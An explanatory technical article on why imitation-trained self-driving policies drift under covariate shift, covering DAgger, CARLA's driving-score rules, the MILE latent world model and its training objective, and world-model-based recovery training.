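# Learned world models and covariate shift in autonomous driving

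## Why a driving policy trained on human driving drifts off course

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car that turns camera images and other inputs into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path for the next few seconds. In current research it is usually a neural network, and engineers mostly train it by imitation. They record people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the drivers did. This needs only recordings, but researchers noticed as early as the 1980s that the network's small errors move the car into positions that are rare in the recordings. A learned world model, a network that predicts what happens after a given action, is one way to supply examples of those positions without putting a real car in danger.

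### Behavior cloning and drift

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Each training example pairs a recorded situation with the action the expert took in it, and training minimizes the average difference between that action and the policy's output. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train image classifiers. According to *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023), ALVINN was the first system to apply behavior cloning to driving from camera images. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, still calls it the dominant approach.

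Suppose the cloned policy holds a heading half a degree to the right of the lane while the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car moves sideways at 15 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.13 m/s. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on either side, so it reaches the line after about six seconds, with no obvious mistake in any single frame. A human driver would have corrected the heading much earlier, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back when the car is near the line and pointing outwards, and the policy's output there is a guess.

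The general name for this is covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a policy was trained on and those it receives when it drives. It can arise from more than small errors. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that a finite set of demonstrations may miss some variations of the task, and that the demonstrations may contain flaws, which a perfect imitator would copy.

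The shift can also come through the policy's own past actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In recordings, a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still braking now, so a network that receives the previous action as an input can predict the current one almost perfectly by repeating it. Once that network brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it goes on braking. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift with a strong feedback loop, and their remedy is to correct for the states the learner reaches. Other researchers had blamed causal confusion, in which the network mistakes a correlate of the driver's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reject that explanation because the network sees every relevant variable in the set-ups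 at issue, and cloning would find the right policy with unlimited data covering every state.

This makes a policy hard to judge from recordings. In open-loop testing, engineers feed the policy recorded situations and compare its outputs with what the driver did. Whatever the policy outputs, the next frame shows the car where the human steered it, so the half-degree error appears as the same small mismatch in every frame and never accumulates. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the same error causes 0.13 m of drift each second. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats a low error on held-out recordings as "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability".

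### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Every step costs something between 0 and 1, and J is the total over the drive. Then

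J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do, so it sees only situations like those in the recordings, and the chance that it makes a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, its behavior has no guarantee, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 on each of at most T remaining steps. Multiplying the probability Tε by the loss T gives the bound T²ε.

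At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving takes T = 600 decisions. If one action in ten thousand is wrong (ε = 0.0001), the chance of a mistake within the minute is at most 6%, and the bound on the extra cost is 600² × 0.0001 = 36, out of a possible 600. For two minutes of driving, the bound rises to 144.

The bound is much lower if the policy is accurate in the situations that it creates for itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1 and the bound for the same minute is 0.06.

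The figures 36 and 0.06 are upper bounds, not forecasts, so the gap between them is easy to over-read. The quadratic bound is tight, because Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches it, but a road where a slightly wrong steering angle does little harm is much more forgiving. Both bounds also count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between braking and not braking better than it suits a steering angle. Finally, the quadratic bound measures ε on the situations the expert encounters, while the linear bound measures it on those the policy encounters, where a freshly cloned policy may do far worse than one error in ten thousand.

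The condition on u is the important one for driving. It stays small when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, as a competent driver can from a drift of 20 cm. But a driver can't undo a collision, and if one wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, u approaches T and the linear bound rises back to 36.

### DAgger, and the trouble with asking an expert

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm with which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell obtained the linear growth. It runs as follows:

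1. The expert drives, and behavior cloning on the recording gives a first policy.
2. The current policy drives, mistakes included, and the system records every situation it gets into. In some versions the expert takes the controls for a random fraction of the steps, which shrinks from round to round.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that would have been right there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the policy trains again on the whole collection.
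5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the best policy on validation is the one to keep.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* tests DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image and set the steering five times a second. Behavior cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. However, DAgger's theoretical guarantee assumes a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks do not have, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

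Step 2 is harmless in a game, but on a road it means letting a policy that its builders know to be unreliable drive among other people until it gets into trouble. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* describes direct testing on the road as the most realistic option, but unsafe. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) proposes letting only policies with a mathematical proof of stability collect data, but its experiments covered only steering, with a small-scale vehicle on an indoor track.

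Step 3 is also awkward because the expert must quickly supply precise steering values for a car that, unlike in normal driving, does not respond to them. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies manual labeling as the limit on how far DAgger scales. The alternative is to stage recoveries, either by having people steer back from bad positions or by having a planning program compute the way back in simulation. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) calls such methods fragile and expensive.

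### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues asked when imitation learning needs an interactive expert. The answer depends on whether the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner will reach. They measure coverage with C, the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does.

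- In the easy regime the network can represent the expert's policy. Enough data drives ε to zero and there is nothing left to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks then common in imitation research all sat here, and that plain behavior cloning solved them, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence about driving.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime the network cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner will reach, if only rarely, so C is finite. The extra cost of cloning is then at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. Given a simulator, the learner can find out which states it tends to reach and give more weight to the matching recorded examples, which brings the growth down to Tε with no further questions to the expert.
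- In the hard regime the network cannot match the expert and the learner reaches states that the expert never visited. No recorded example exists to give more weight to, and only an interactive expert helps.

If the learner is near the edge of the lane 50 times as often as the expert, then C = 50, and with u = 1 the bound for the earlier minute of driving is 3, well below 36 but still far above 0.06. Ordinary lane drift probably falls in the Goldilocks regime, because human drivers also wander a little and correct themselves. The last second before a crash seems closer to the hard regime, because careful drivers hardly ever record one.

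### CARLA and the driving score

The re-weighting remedy needs a simulator, and so does any version of DAgger that keeps a bad policy off real roads. The usual choice in research is CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built on a commercial game engine. It renders streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather, sends the policy camera images, and moves the car according to the policy's commands. Researchers can stage events too dangerous to stage on a real street, such as a child running out in front of the car. The original release had two towns, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained policies in Town 1 and tested them in Town 2, partly in weather absent from training.

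Most of the literature reports the metrics defined by CARLA's public leaderboard. Route completion is the percentage of the assigned route that the car covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1 and falls with every collision or traffic offence. A route's driving score is the product of the two, with a maximum of 100, and the overall score is the average over routes.

CARLA has changed how it calculates the penalty, so scores from different versions are not comparable. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, which Popov and colleagues used, each offence multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. Version 2.0 also used multiplication. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, the penalty is 1 / (1 + the sum of the offences' coefficients), where the coefficient is 0.70 for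 hitting a vehicle and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian.

CARLA made the change because teams had found that they could score higher by stopping early. For example, under the 1.0 rules, a policy that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route scores 6 after one tenth and 7.2 after two. Its score then falls with every further tenth, to 0.6 at the finish, so it does best by stopping after the second crash. Under the 2.1 rules, the same policy scores 5.9 after one tenth, 8.3 after two and 12.5 if it completes the route.

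### Self-induced and external shift

In driving, the term "covariate shift" covers two different problems. Self-induced shift comes from the policy's own earlier actions, as when the car has drifted towards the kerb and the camera shows a view that the human drivers never recorded. External shift comes from a change in the world, such as a new town or a lorry lying across the road, and can happen even when the car is correctly positioned in its lane. A policy that copied its expert without any error would avoid self-induced shift, but it could still fail in a new town.

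Self-induced and external shift occur together in practice. For example, faded lane markings in an unfamiliar town raise the policy's error at each step, the car begins to drift, and the policy then faces both. Training on the policy's own mistakes directly addresses self-induced shift because it supplies the situations missing from the human driving data. It helps with external shift only if the changed scene resembles something the policy has learned to handle. DAgger's guarantee is similarly limited to the states the policy visits in the training environment.

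In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) started with SimLingo, a camera-based policy trained on fixed expert recordings in CARLA. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes, and near-collisions were much rarer in its training data than in its own driving. Zhong and colleagues let the policy drive until it got into trouble, had an expert program with access to the exact scene take over, and retrained the policy on about 51,000 of the resulting examples mixed with the original data.

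The standard expert program responds to a predicted collision mostly by braking along its planned path. When Zhong and colleagues simulated its advice for the moments before a crash, some of that advice still led to the crash. They therefore let the program swerve as well and, where a plan avoided the collision in a short forward simulation, kept only plans that did. Leaving out the examples from before the takeover lowered the success rate by 5.6 points, which suggests that the policy learns something from examples of preventing trouble that it does not learn from examples of getting out of it.

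After recovery training, the share of routes driven successfully rose from 67.3% to 73.3% on Bench2Drive, which tests familiar kinds of scenario. Fail2Drive pairs ordinary scenarios with altered ones that have unfamiliar objects and layouts. Success there rose from 55% to 63% on the altered scenarios and from 79.3% to 80.3% on the ordinary ones, the latter well within the variation between training runs. The gap between the two therefore narrowed from about 24 points to 17. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned a general habit of slowing down when something blocks the way, which carried over to a fully blocked road that its training never included. Their hypothesis fits the idea that recovery training helps with external shift when the new scenes resemble those in training. They had also replaced part of SimLingo's network before retraining, so some of the improvement may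 come from that change.

### World models

Artists and programmers built CARLA's streets and wrote the rules for its pedestrians. A world model does a similar job with a network that learns from recordings to predict the next state from past states and actions. The state may be an image of the road or a latent state, a compact vector that the network uses to represent the scene. The policy chooses a steering command, the model predicts the resulting state, and the policy responds to that prediction. Repeating these steps produces a chain of states called a rollout, in which the policy can drift towards the kerb and practise recovering without a real car. Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA train their policy to choose actions that bring the predicted states back towards those in the human recordings, so the recordings replace the expert that DAgger has to query. However, the world model is trained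 on the same kind of careful driving, and the method doesn't guarantee that its predictions are accurate near the kerb.

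## How a latent world model is built and trained

MILE (Model-based Imitation LEarning) was the first camera-only system to learn the road layout, the other traffic and the car's own behavior in a single model of city driving. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), Hu, Corrado and colleagues trained it on 32 hours of an expert's driving recorded in the CARLA simulator. The expert was a neural network that had learned by trial and error with direct access to the simulator's overhead map. MILE received only front camera images, a small route map and the current speed. It never drove during training, so it learned only from situations that the expert had reached.

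The design descends from Dreamer, a method for playing games and controlling simulated robots. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to an earlier system, PlaNet, which predicted compact latent states instead of pixels, so a planner could compare actions without generating an image for each one. Dreamer then trained a policy on rollouts in that latent space. Dreamer needs a reward that scores each state, whereas MILE replaces the reward with the expert's recorded actions. MILE also uses larger images, 600 × 960 pixels compared with about 64 × 64 in the earlier systems. When its images were shrunk to 75 × 120 pixels, MILE ran 3.07 red lights per kilometre, compared with 0.13 at full size.

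### One time step through MILE

MILE processes five frames a second. Suppose the car is following a van towards a junction when a new camera image arrives.

The observation encoder crops the image to 320 × 832 pixels and extracts features with a standard image-recognition network. It estimates the probability that each feature lies at each of 37 distances from the camera. It uses these estimates and the camera's known position to place the features in three-dimensional space, then sums them on an overhead grid of 48 × 48 cells. A second network compresses the grid, the route map and the speed into one vector x of 512 numbers.

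Meanwhile, a recurrent cell, a small network that applies the same update at every step, combines the previous history, the previous latent state and the action into a new history vector, h, of 1,024 numbers. This vector is the car's memory, and the model can use it to keep track of a cyclist who has just disappeared behind the van.

Two networks then estimate the rest of the latent state, a vector s of 512 numbers. The prior network predicts s from the history alone. The posterior network also uses x, so its estimate can reflect that the van's brake lights have just come on. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 512 numbers, and the model draws s at random from the resulting distribution. This randomness lets the model represent more than one possible future. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the same starting point led to a rollout in which the car drove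 through a green light and another in which the light turned red and the car stopped.

Finally, a decoder turns h and s into an overhead map of the surroundings, and the policy turns h and s into acceleration and steering. The full design also has an image decoder.

| Part of MILE | Input | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation encoder | image, route map, speed | x, 512 numbers | 34.9 million |
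| Recurrent cell | previous h, s and action | h, 1,024 numbers | 6.9 million |
| Posterior network | h and x | distribution of s, 512 numbers | 3.9 million |
| Prior network | h | distribution of s, 512 numbers | 2.1 million |
| Overhead-map decoder | h and s | 192 × 192 cells, 8 classes | 34.2 million |
| Policy | h and s | acceleration and steering | 5.9 million |

The table follows the layer-by-layer listing in the appendix of Hu and colleagues, where the action is an input to the recurrent cell. In their main text, the action is instead an input to the prior and posterior networks. In both versions, the predicted next state depends on what the car does.

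The model can continue without a camera by leaving out the encoder and the posterior. The policy chooses an action from h and s, the recurrent cell updates h, the prior supplies a new s, and the loop repeats. These three parts hold about 15 million of the 88 million parameters, and no step produces an image, so long rollouts take little compute.

### Why the state is one short vector

The cropped image holds about 800,000 values, and h and s together hold 1,536. Networks that reconstruct images usually keep far more, often a grid of 100,000 values or more. Hu and colleagues used fewer because the prior has to predict every value in s, and each added value makes it harder for the prior to match the posterior, which itself keeps changing during training.

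One experiment replaced the 512-number state vector with grids of roughly 37,000, 74,000 and 147,000 numbers. Driving in the CARLA simulator got worse as the state grew, even though a larger state can store more information.

The gap widened when the model ran continuously. MILE can rebuild its state from the last 12 frames at every step, which runs at 6.2 Hz, or keep a single state and update it with each new image, which runs at 43 Hz. Both methods drove about equally well with the 512-number vector, but with the grids the continuously updated version did much worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned to discard information that was no longer relevant.

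### The training objective

Training adjusts all these networks together so that the model assigns a high probability to what the recordings contain: the images o, the overhead maps y and the expert's actions a. The exact probability would require an average over every possible sequence of latent states, which is out of reach. Hu and colleagues therefore maximize a quantity that can never exceed it, called a variational lower bound:

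log p(o, y, a) ≥ Σₜ E[ log p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + log p(yₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, sₜ) ] − Σₜ E[ KL( q(sₜ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here q is the posterior, p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) is the prior, and E is an average over latent states drawn from the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The inequality is easiest to see for a single step. For any q, the log-probability of the data equals the average log-probability of the data given s, minus the divergence of q from the prior, plus the divergence of q from the exact posterior. We cannot compute the last term, but a divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

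Each term in the bound becomes a familiar training loss:

- The image term is the squared error between the decoded image and the real one. In the experiments, however, Hu and colleagues set its weight to zero "for simplicity", so the MILE that they tested never had to reconstruct an image.
- The overhead-map term is the classification error on a map of 38.4 × 38.4 m, in which each cell is background, road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian or one of three traffic-light colors. It forces the state to record where things are. The labels come from the simulator, and a real car would need some other source for them.
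- The action term is the absolute difference between the policy's output and the expert's action. This is behavior cloning, with the latent state in place of the raw image.
- The KL term is a penalty on the difference between the posterior and the prior. It trains the prior to predict what the posterior will find once the image arrives, and no other term in the bound does so.

For one number in the state, let the posterior have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the prior μ₂ and σ₂. Then

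KL = ln(σ₂ / σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

If the prior and posterior both have variance 1, the prior mean is 0, and the posterior mean, which takes the image into account, is 0.5, then the logarithm in the KL divergence is 0 and the remaining terms give (1 + 0.25) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.125. The image therefore supplied 0.125 nats of information that the prediction lacked (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the means were a full unit apart, the divergence would be 0.5 nats, four times as much.

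The penalty also depends on the width of the prior. For the same miss, it would be 1.31 nats if the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, and 0.35 nats if it were 2. Because a narrow prediction that misses is penalized much more than a vague one, training favors a wide prior where the future is uncertain.

The loss weights the action term by 1, the map term by 0.1 and the KL term by 0.001. If all 512 numbers were off by the margin in the example, the divergence would total 64 nats and add 0.064 to the loss. Training also includes some prediction over several steps. At each step, with probability 0.25, s is drawn from the prior instead of the posterior, so the decoder and policy have to work from the predicted state. Three such draws in a row have a probability of under 2%, so the model is mostly trained to predict 0.2 or 0.4 seconds ahead.

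### Why the state must depend on the car's action

Ordinary image recognition assumes that each picture is independent of the others and of the network's outputs. Hu (2022), in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, points out that this assumption fails for a driving agent, because what the camera shows depends on how the agent has steered. A model that predicted the next state from history alone, without the agent's action, would make the same prediction whether the car braked or accelerated, so a policy could not learn from it what its mistakes lead to.

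The action moves the car, which changes its view and its distance to everything else. It can also change what other people do. For example, a driver in the next lane may brake to let the car merge, or speed up to close the gap.

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, modeled how the car's actions affect its own motion but deliberately ignored how they affect other traffic. They assumed that all other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording, like trains on fixed rails. This made the problem small enough to solve with a table. For each recorded moment, they divided the car's possible situations into 96 × 96 positions, 4 speeds and 5 headings, for a total of 184,320 combinations. A simple model of the car's motion, fitted to 2,400 frames of random driving, predicted the result of each of 28 actions. Working backwards from the end of the recording,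 they calculated how much reward each action would lead to, then trained a camera-based policy to prefer the actions with high values. The table includes positions the recorded car never occupied, so it provides training targets for recovering from mistakes that don't appear in the recording.

Chen and colleagues say that the assumption is false both in the simulator and on real roads. Their policy still took first place on the CARLA leaderboard in 2021, with a driving score of 31.4 against 25.0 for the previous leader. They also trained Dreamer, which learns the full dynamics, on the same fixed recordings. In an unfamiliar town with empty roads, it completed 44% of the straight routes and none of the routes with a turn, even though the simulator gave it the location of everything. Their own policy completed every route of both kinds from camera images. Chen and colleagues suspect that the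 recordings, which are mostly of straight driving, contained too few turns for Dreamer to learn from.

A model built on a simple but wrong assumption can evidently outperform a general model trained on too little data. The example value tables in the paper look only 1.25 seconds ahead, which probably also helped because other drivers have little time to react. The assumption should do more harm in a slow merge, which depends on whether another driver makes room.

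MILE drops the assumption that other vehicles move regardless of what the self-driving car does. It represents the road and other vehicles in a single latent state and uses the car's action to predict how that state changes. But Hu and colleagues did not test a version without the action input, so their results don't show how much of MILE's performance depends on it or whether the model learned how traffic reacts to the car.

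### MILE's results in 2022

Hu and colleagues trained MILE in four CARLA towns under four weather conditions, then tested it on ten routes in Town05 under four weather conditions absent from training. This tests external shift, but the results also reflect self-induced shift because the policy controlled the car. Averaged over three runs, MILE reached a driving score of 61.1. The best earlier system, LAV, scored 46.5 even though it also used lidar, and the expert scored 88.4.

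MILE scored almost the same, 61.4, in a town and weather that it had trained on. But that town was harder, and the expert scored only 81.5 there. Relative to the expert, MILE did worse in the new town, where it trailed by 27 points, compared with about 20 in the familiar one.

Hu and colleagues removed parts one at a time to find out which mattered. They also report a cumulative reward, which falls whenever the car strays from the center of the lane, drives at the wrong speed or commits an offence. This reward is more informative about drift than the driving score, which does not change until something goes wrong.

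| Version of MILE (2022) | Driving score | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.1 ± 3.2 | 7,621 ± 460 |
| Without the KL term | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 6,084 ± 1,429 |
| Without three-dimensional lifting | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 4,564 ± 1,791 |
| From a single frame, without memory | 59.6 ± 3.6 | 6,630 ± 168 |
| Without the overhead map | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 7,183 ± 107 |

Removing the KL term, which makes MILE a world model, did not lower the driving score. The reward fell, but by about as much as it varied between runs. The single-frame version, which is close to plain behavior cloning with an overhead map as a side task, scored 13 points above LAV. Most of MILE's lead in 2022 therefore seems to come from how it processes images and from its training data. The complete model does rely on its memory, though. When Hu and colleagues added noise to the stored state of the continuously updated version, its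 driving score dropped from 62.1 to 48.8.

Hu and colleagues also tested the predictions directly by cutting off the camera for the first part of every two-second window, so that MILE drove from predicted states alone. The driving score held up until the blind part reached 30% of the window, or 0.6 seconds. Beyond that it declined, though even at 60% it stayed above the single-frame version's score. The paper shows examples in which the car drives through a roundabout and swerves past a motorcyclist using only its predictions.

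These results show that the prior is accurate enough to steer by for about three steps. They are weaker evidence about recovery, because each blind stretch began from a state that the model had just corrected with real images, usually with the car well placed in its lane. The test therefore included few of the situations near the kerb where cloned policies fail.

### Three uses of a world model

Engineers can use a world model in three ways, and for covariate shift the choice between them matters more than the architecture.

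Engineers can use a latent world model as an extra training signal. The network learns to predict the future of recorded drives as a side task, which pushes its internal features to represent motion and layout. Engineers may remove the prediction part before putting the network in a car. MILE (2022) mostly worked this way. Its policy learned from the expert's actions on recorded sequences, with some practice on states from the prior.

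A world model can also serve as a training environment, in which the policy learns from rollouts of its own actions. Dreamer works this way, as do the methods that teach recovery with samples from the prior. The environment need not be latent. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents a world model used as a simulator to further train a driving policy. Six versions of the policy ranked in the same order in this simulator as in road tests, for both hazardous lane changes and late braking.

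The remaining use is planning at run time. An onboard model predicts the outcomes of several candidate plans, and the car drives the best one. PlaNet did this for simulated robots. Planning requires a way to score the outcomes, and Hu and colleagues named the lack of a reward function learned from expert data as the obstacle to planning with MILE. A planner can reject a plan that leads over the kerb, but it doesn't change the policy. If the car is already badly placed and all the candidates are poor, choosing among them helps little.

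Of the three uses of a world model, only its use as a training environment lets the policy learn from the consequences of its own errors, and the policy can learn from them only as well as the model predicts them. One system can combine these uses, which makes it easy to credit a model with a benefit that comes from a use the system doesn't include.

### World-action models and recorded actions

In 2026, many groups are building world-action models, which learn to predict both the future scene and the car's own plan from shared features. Most start from large networks that companies have already trained to generate video. Some generate future video while driving, before or alongside every plan, and others predict the future only during training.

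*AR-WAM* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from Toyota, compared different amounts of future prediction at run time within one model. On NAVHARD, a set of difficult scenes, a single quick prediction pass raised the score from 37.3 without prediction to 38.6. Ten passes raised it only to 38.8 and took more than four times as long as one.

Future prediction also seems useful as an extra training signal on real roads. In *EponaX*, the Horizon Robotics World Model Team (2026) trained a model on about 35,000 hours of driving to predict images, depth and object classes up to 20 seconds ahead, then removed the parts that make these predictions before installing the model in a car. On a 20 km lap in Shanghai, a version trained to predict one second ahead needed 23 interventions by the safety driver, while a version trained to predict 1 to 20 seconds ahead needed five. Each version drove only one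 lap and the traffic differed between laps, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

But none of this exposes the policy to its own errors. In training on recordings, as in open-loop testing, the next example starts from where the human left the car, whatever the policy planned. The prediction part learns how the scene changed under the human's steering, so EponaX gives it the car's recorded movement as an input. Predicting further ahead only shows it more of the human's driving.

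The Horizon Robotics team trained one version of EponaX with the car's current action as an input and one without. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded frames, the version with the input scored slightly higher, 90.7 against 90.2. On the road, it needed 63 interventions in one lap, while the other version needed eight. It tended to keep doing the same thing when the traffic changed, and it moved off properly at only 13% of opportunities, against 92% for the other version. This is the same fault as in Spencer and colleagues' yellow-light example, and 35,000 hours of learning to predict the future did not remove it.

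Several tests that sound more demanding have the same limitation. Luo and colleagues ran AR-WAM through 138 complete recordings in order, and it kept its memory from frame to frame, but its plans did not affect the frames it saw next. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning, which raised its NAVSIM score from 91.5 to 94.0, close to the human drivers' 94.8. But the reward for each plan came from rules applied to the recorded scene, and the plan did not affect the next scene.

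*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests policies whose plans affect what they see next, using 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets and render each new view from wherever the policy has taken the car. WA-JEPA, a world-action model, scores 91.7 on NAVSIM but passed 9% of the turns in AlpaSim, 33% in Odyssey and 68% in HUGSIM. Policies of other designs also failed many turns, so the weakness is not limited to world-action models. The recorded human drives passed between 88% and 100%.

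The failures look like covariate shift caused by the policy's own driving. In HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds, and the same policy often succeeded from one start and failed from another. Successful and failed drives looked similar on the approach and diverged inside the junction, where the policy undercorrected an error of a few degrees. Rotating the planned paths by the size of that error, typically under two degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns they tried.

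Gao and colleagues then trained a lane-keeping policy in two stages. Learning from recorded human driving raised its pass rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and DAgger in the simulator then raised it to 76%. Without the labels for the policy's own states, the pass rate was 9 points lower in AlpaSim, which is only part of the second stage's gain. It was 14 and 15 points lower in the other two simulators, so the labels also helped in simulators where the policy had never trained.

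The predictor in a world-action model learns from actions that human drivers chose for a reason, so replacing the recorded actions with the policy's may not be enough to predict their effects. Wang and colleagues warn that such recordings do not isolate the effect of an action, because something outside the model's inputs may have caused both the action and the outcome. If drivers usually brake because the vehicle ahead is about to stop, a model can learn that braking makes the vehicle ahead stop.

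*AnyGoal* (2026), which is not about driving, measured how much a model's prediction changed when the state was held fixed and only the action changed. In a navigation task where the expert nearly always heads for a narrow passage, the size of this change varied with the regions the expert's habits favored, which suggests that the model relied partly on those habits. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tested whether two driving world models could predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently, using a simulator that could replay the same scene with either action. Neither model's direct predictions matched the true outcome, even over a short period in which the car's action had no effect on the other traffic.

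## Learning to recover inside the latent space

To practise recovering from its own mistakes, a camera-based policy must train on views of the road from the positions those mistakes put the car in. A simulator can render these views, but according to the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, rendering camera images inside the training loop takes a lot of compute, and what a policy learns from rendered images may not carry over to real ones. A latent world model predicts a latent state instead of an image, and the policy responds directly to that state.

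Popov and colleagues built a system much like MILE, with a history network, a posterior, a prior and a policy. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they also ran experiments on recovery itself. Their image encoder starts from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels to extract general visual features, and compares the current camera image with the previous one to detect motion.

### One training episode

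Each training example is an episode of 12 frames at 10 Hz, or 1.2 seconds of an expert's driving. For every frame, training goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the two latest images, the planned route and the speed into one vector of 512 numbers.
2. The posterior estimates the latent state from that vector, the history and the action that the expert took one frame earlier.
3. The prior predicts the same latent state without the vector. It uses the history and the action that the policy, not the expert, chose one frame earlier.
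4. The system picks the posterior or the prior at random, draws a sample from it and carries that sample forward.
5. The policy chooses steering and acceleration, and the loss compares its choice with the expert's action.

When step 4 picks the prior, the policy has to continue from the state that the world model predicts its own action will lead to. Popov and colleagues describe this as a form of exploration because the sampled state may be unusual. They do not report how often the system picks the prior. In MILE the probability was 0.25.

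After the last frame, training backpropagates through the whole episode. Suppose that in frame 3 the policy steers a little too far right. The prior for frame 4 then predicts a car slightly right of center, while the image for frame 4 shows the road from the middle of the lane, where the expert drove. The KL term measures the mismatch between the prior and the estimate based on the image. Its gradient passes back through the prior to the action in frame 3 and, through the history, to earlier actions. The update changes the policy so that its actions lead to states closer to the expert's.

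Like MILE's, the loss has image, overhead map, action and KL penalty terms. Popov and colleagues' printed formula gives the image term the opposite sign to the map and action terms. This cannot be right whether training maximizes or minimizes the loss, so MILE's version is the better guide.

The in-car computer runs only the encoder, the history network, the posterior and the policy, at about 10 Hz. It does not run the world model, so whatever the system has learned about recovery must already be in those four networks.

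### What pulls the car back

A case with a single number shows how the loss teaches a correction. Let the latent state be the car's offset from the middle of the lane, and suppose that the imagined car has drifted to 0.5. The world model predicts that the next offset is the current one plus a, where a is the steering action. In the recording, the expert was in the middle of the lane and steered straight, so the logged offset and the logged action are both 0. If the prior and the posterior both have a variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means, and the loss is

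(0.5 + a)² / 2 + w|a|

where w is the weight of the imitation term relative to the KL term. With w = 0 the best action is −0.5, straight back to the middle. With w = 0.2 it is −0.3, which leaves the car at 0.2. Once w reaches 0.5, the best action is 0 and the car stays where it is.

The imitation term therefore opposes recovery, because its target is still steering straight, the correct action from the expert's own position, even though the imagined car is somewhere else. In DAgger, the expert would label the car at 0.5 with a negative steering value. Here no expert provides that label, and only the KL term rewards steering back.

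The balance between the two terms therefore matters a great deal, but Popov and colleagues do not report their weights. MILE used weights of 1 for the action and 0.001 for the KL term, which would make w equal to 1,000 in the one-number case. That case understates the KL term's influence, because a real drift would change many of the state's 512 numbers at once. At an offset of 0.5, if all of them changed equally, each would have to shift by about one standard deviation before the KL term outweighed the imitation term.

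Gradients over several frames help because a correction in the first frame of an episode reduces the offset in all 11 later frames, while the imitation term penalizes it only once. With w = 1, the best correction is 0 if the loss counts only the next frame and about −0.41 if it counts all 11. This matters more with real steering, which acts with a delay. A steering command that accelerates the car sideways at 2 m/s² for one frame moves it 1 cm within that frame but leaves it moving sideways at 0.2 m/s, so by the end of the episode it has moved about 20 cm. The command would hardly change a loss that covered only the next frame.

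This benefit lasts only while the rollout is imagined. Once the system carries forward a posterior sample, the state again depends on a real image from the expert's position, and most of the imagined drift disappears. At MILE's probability of 0.25, imagined stretches rarely last more than two frames, or 0.2 seconds at 10 Hz. This makes the unreported probability one of the method's most important numbers.

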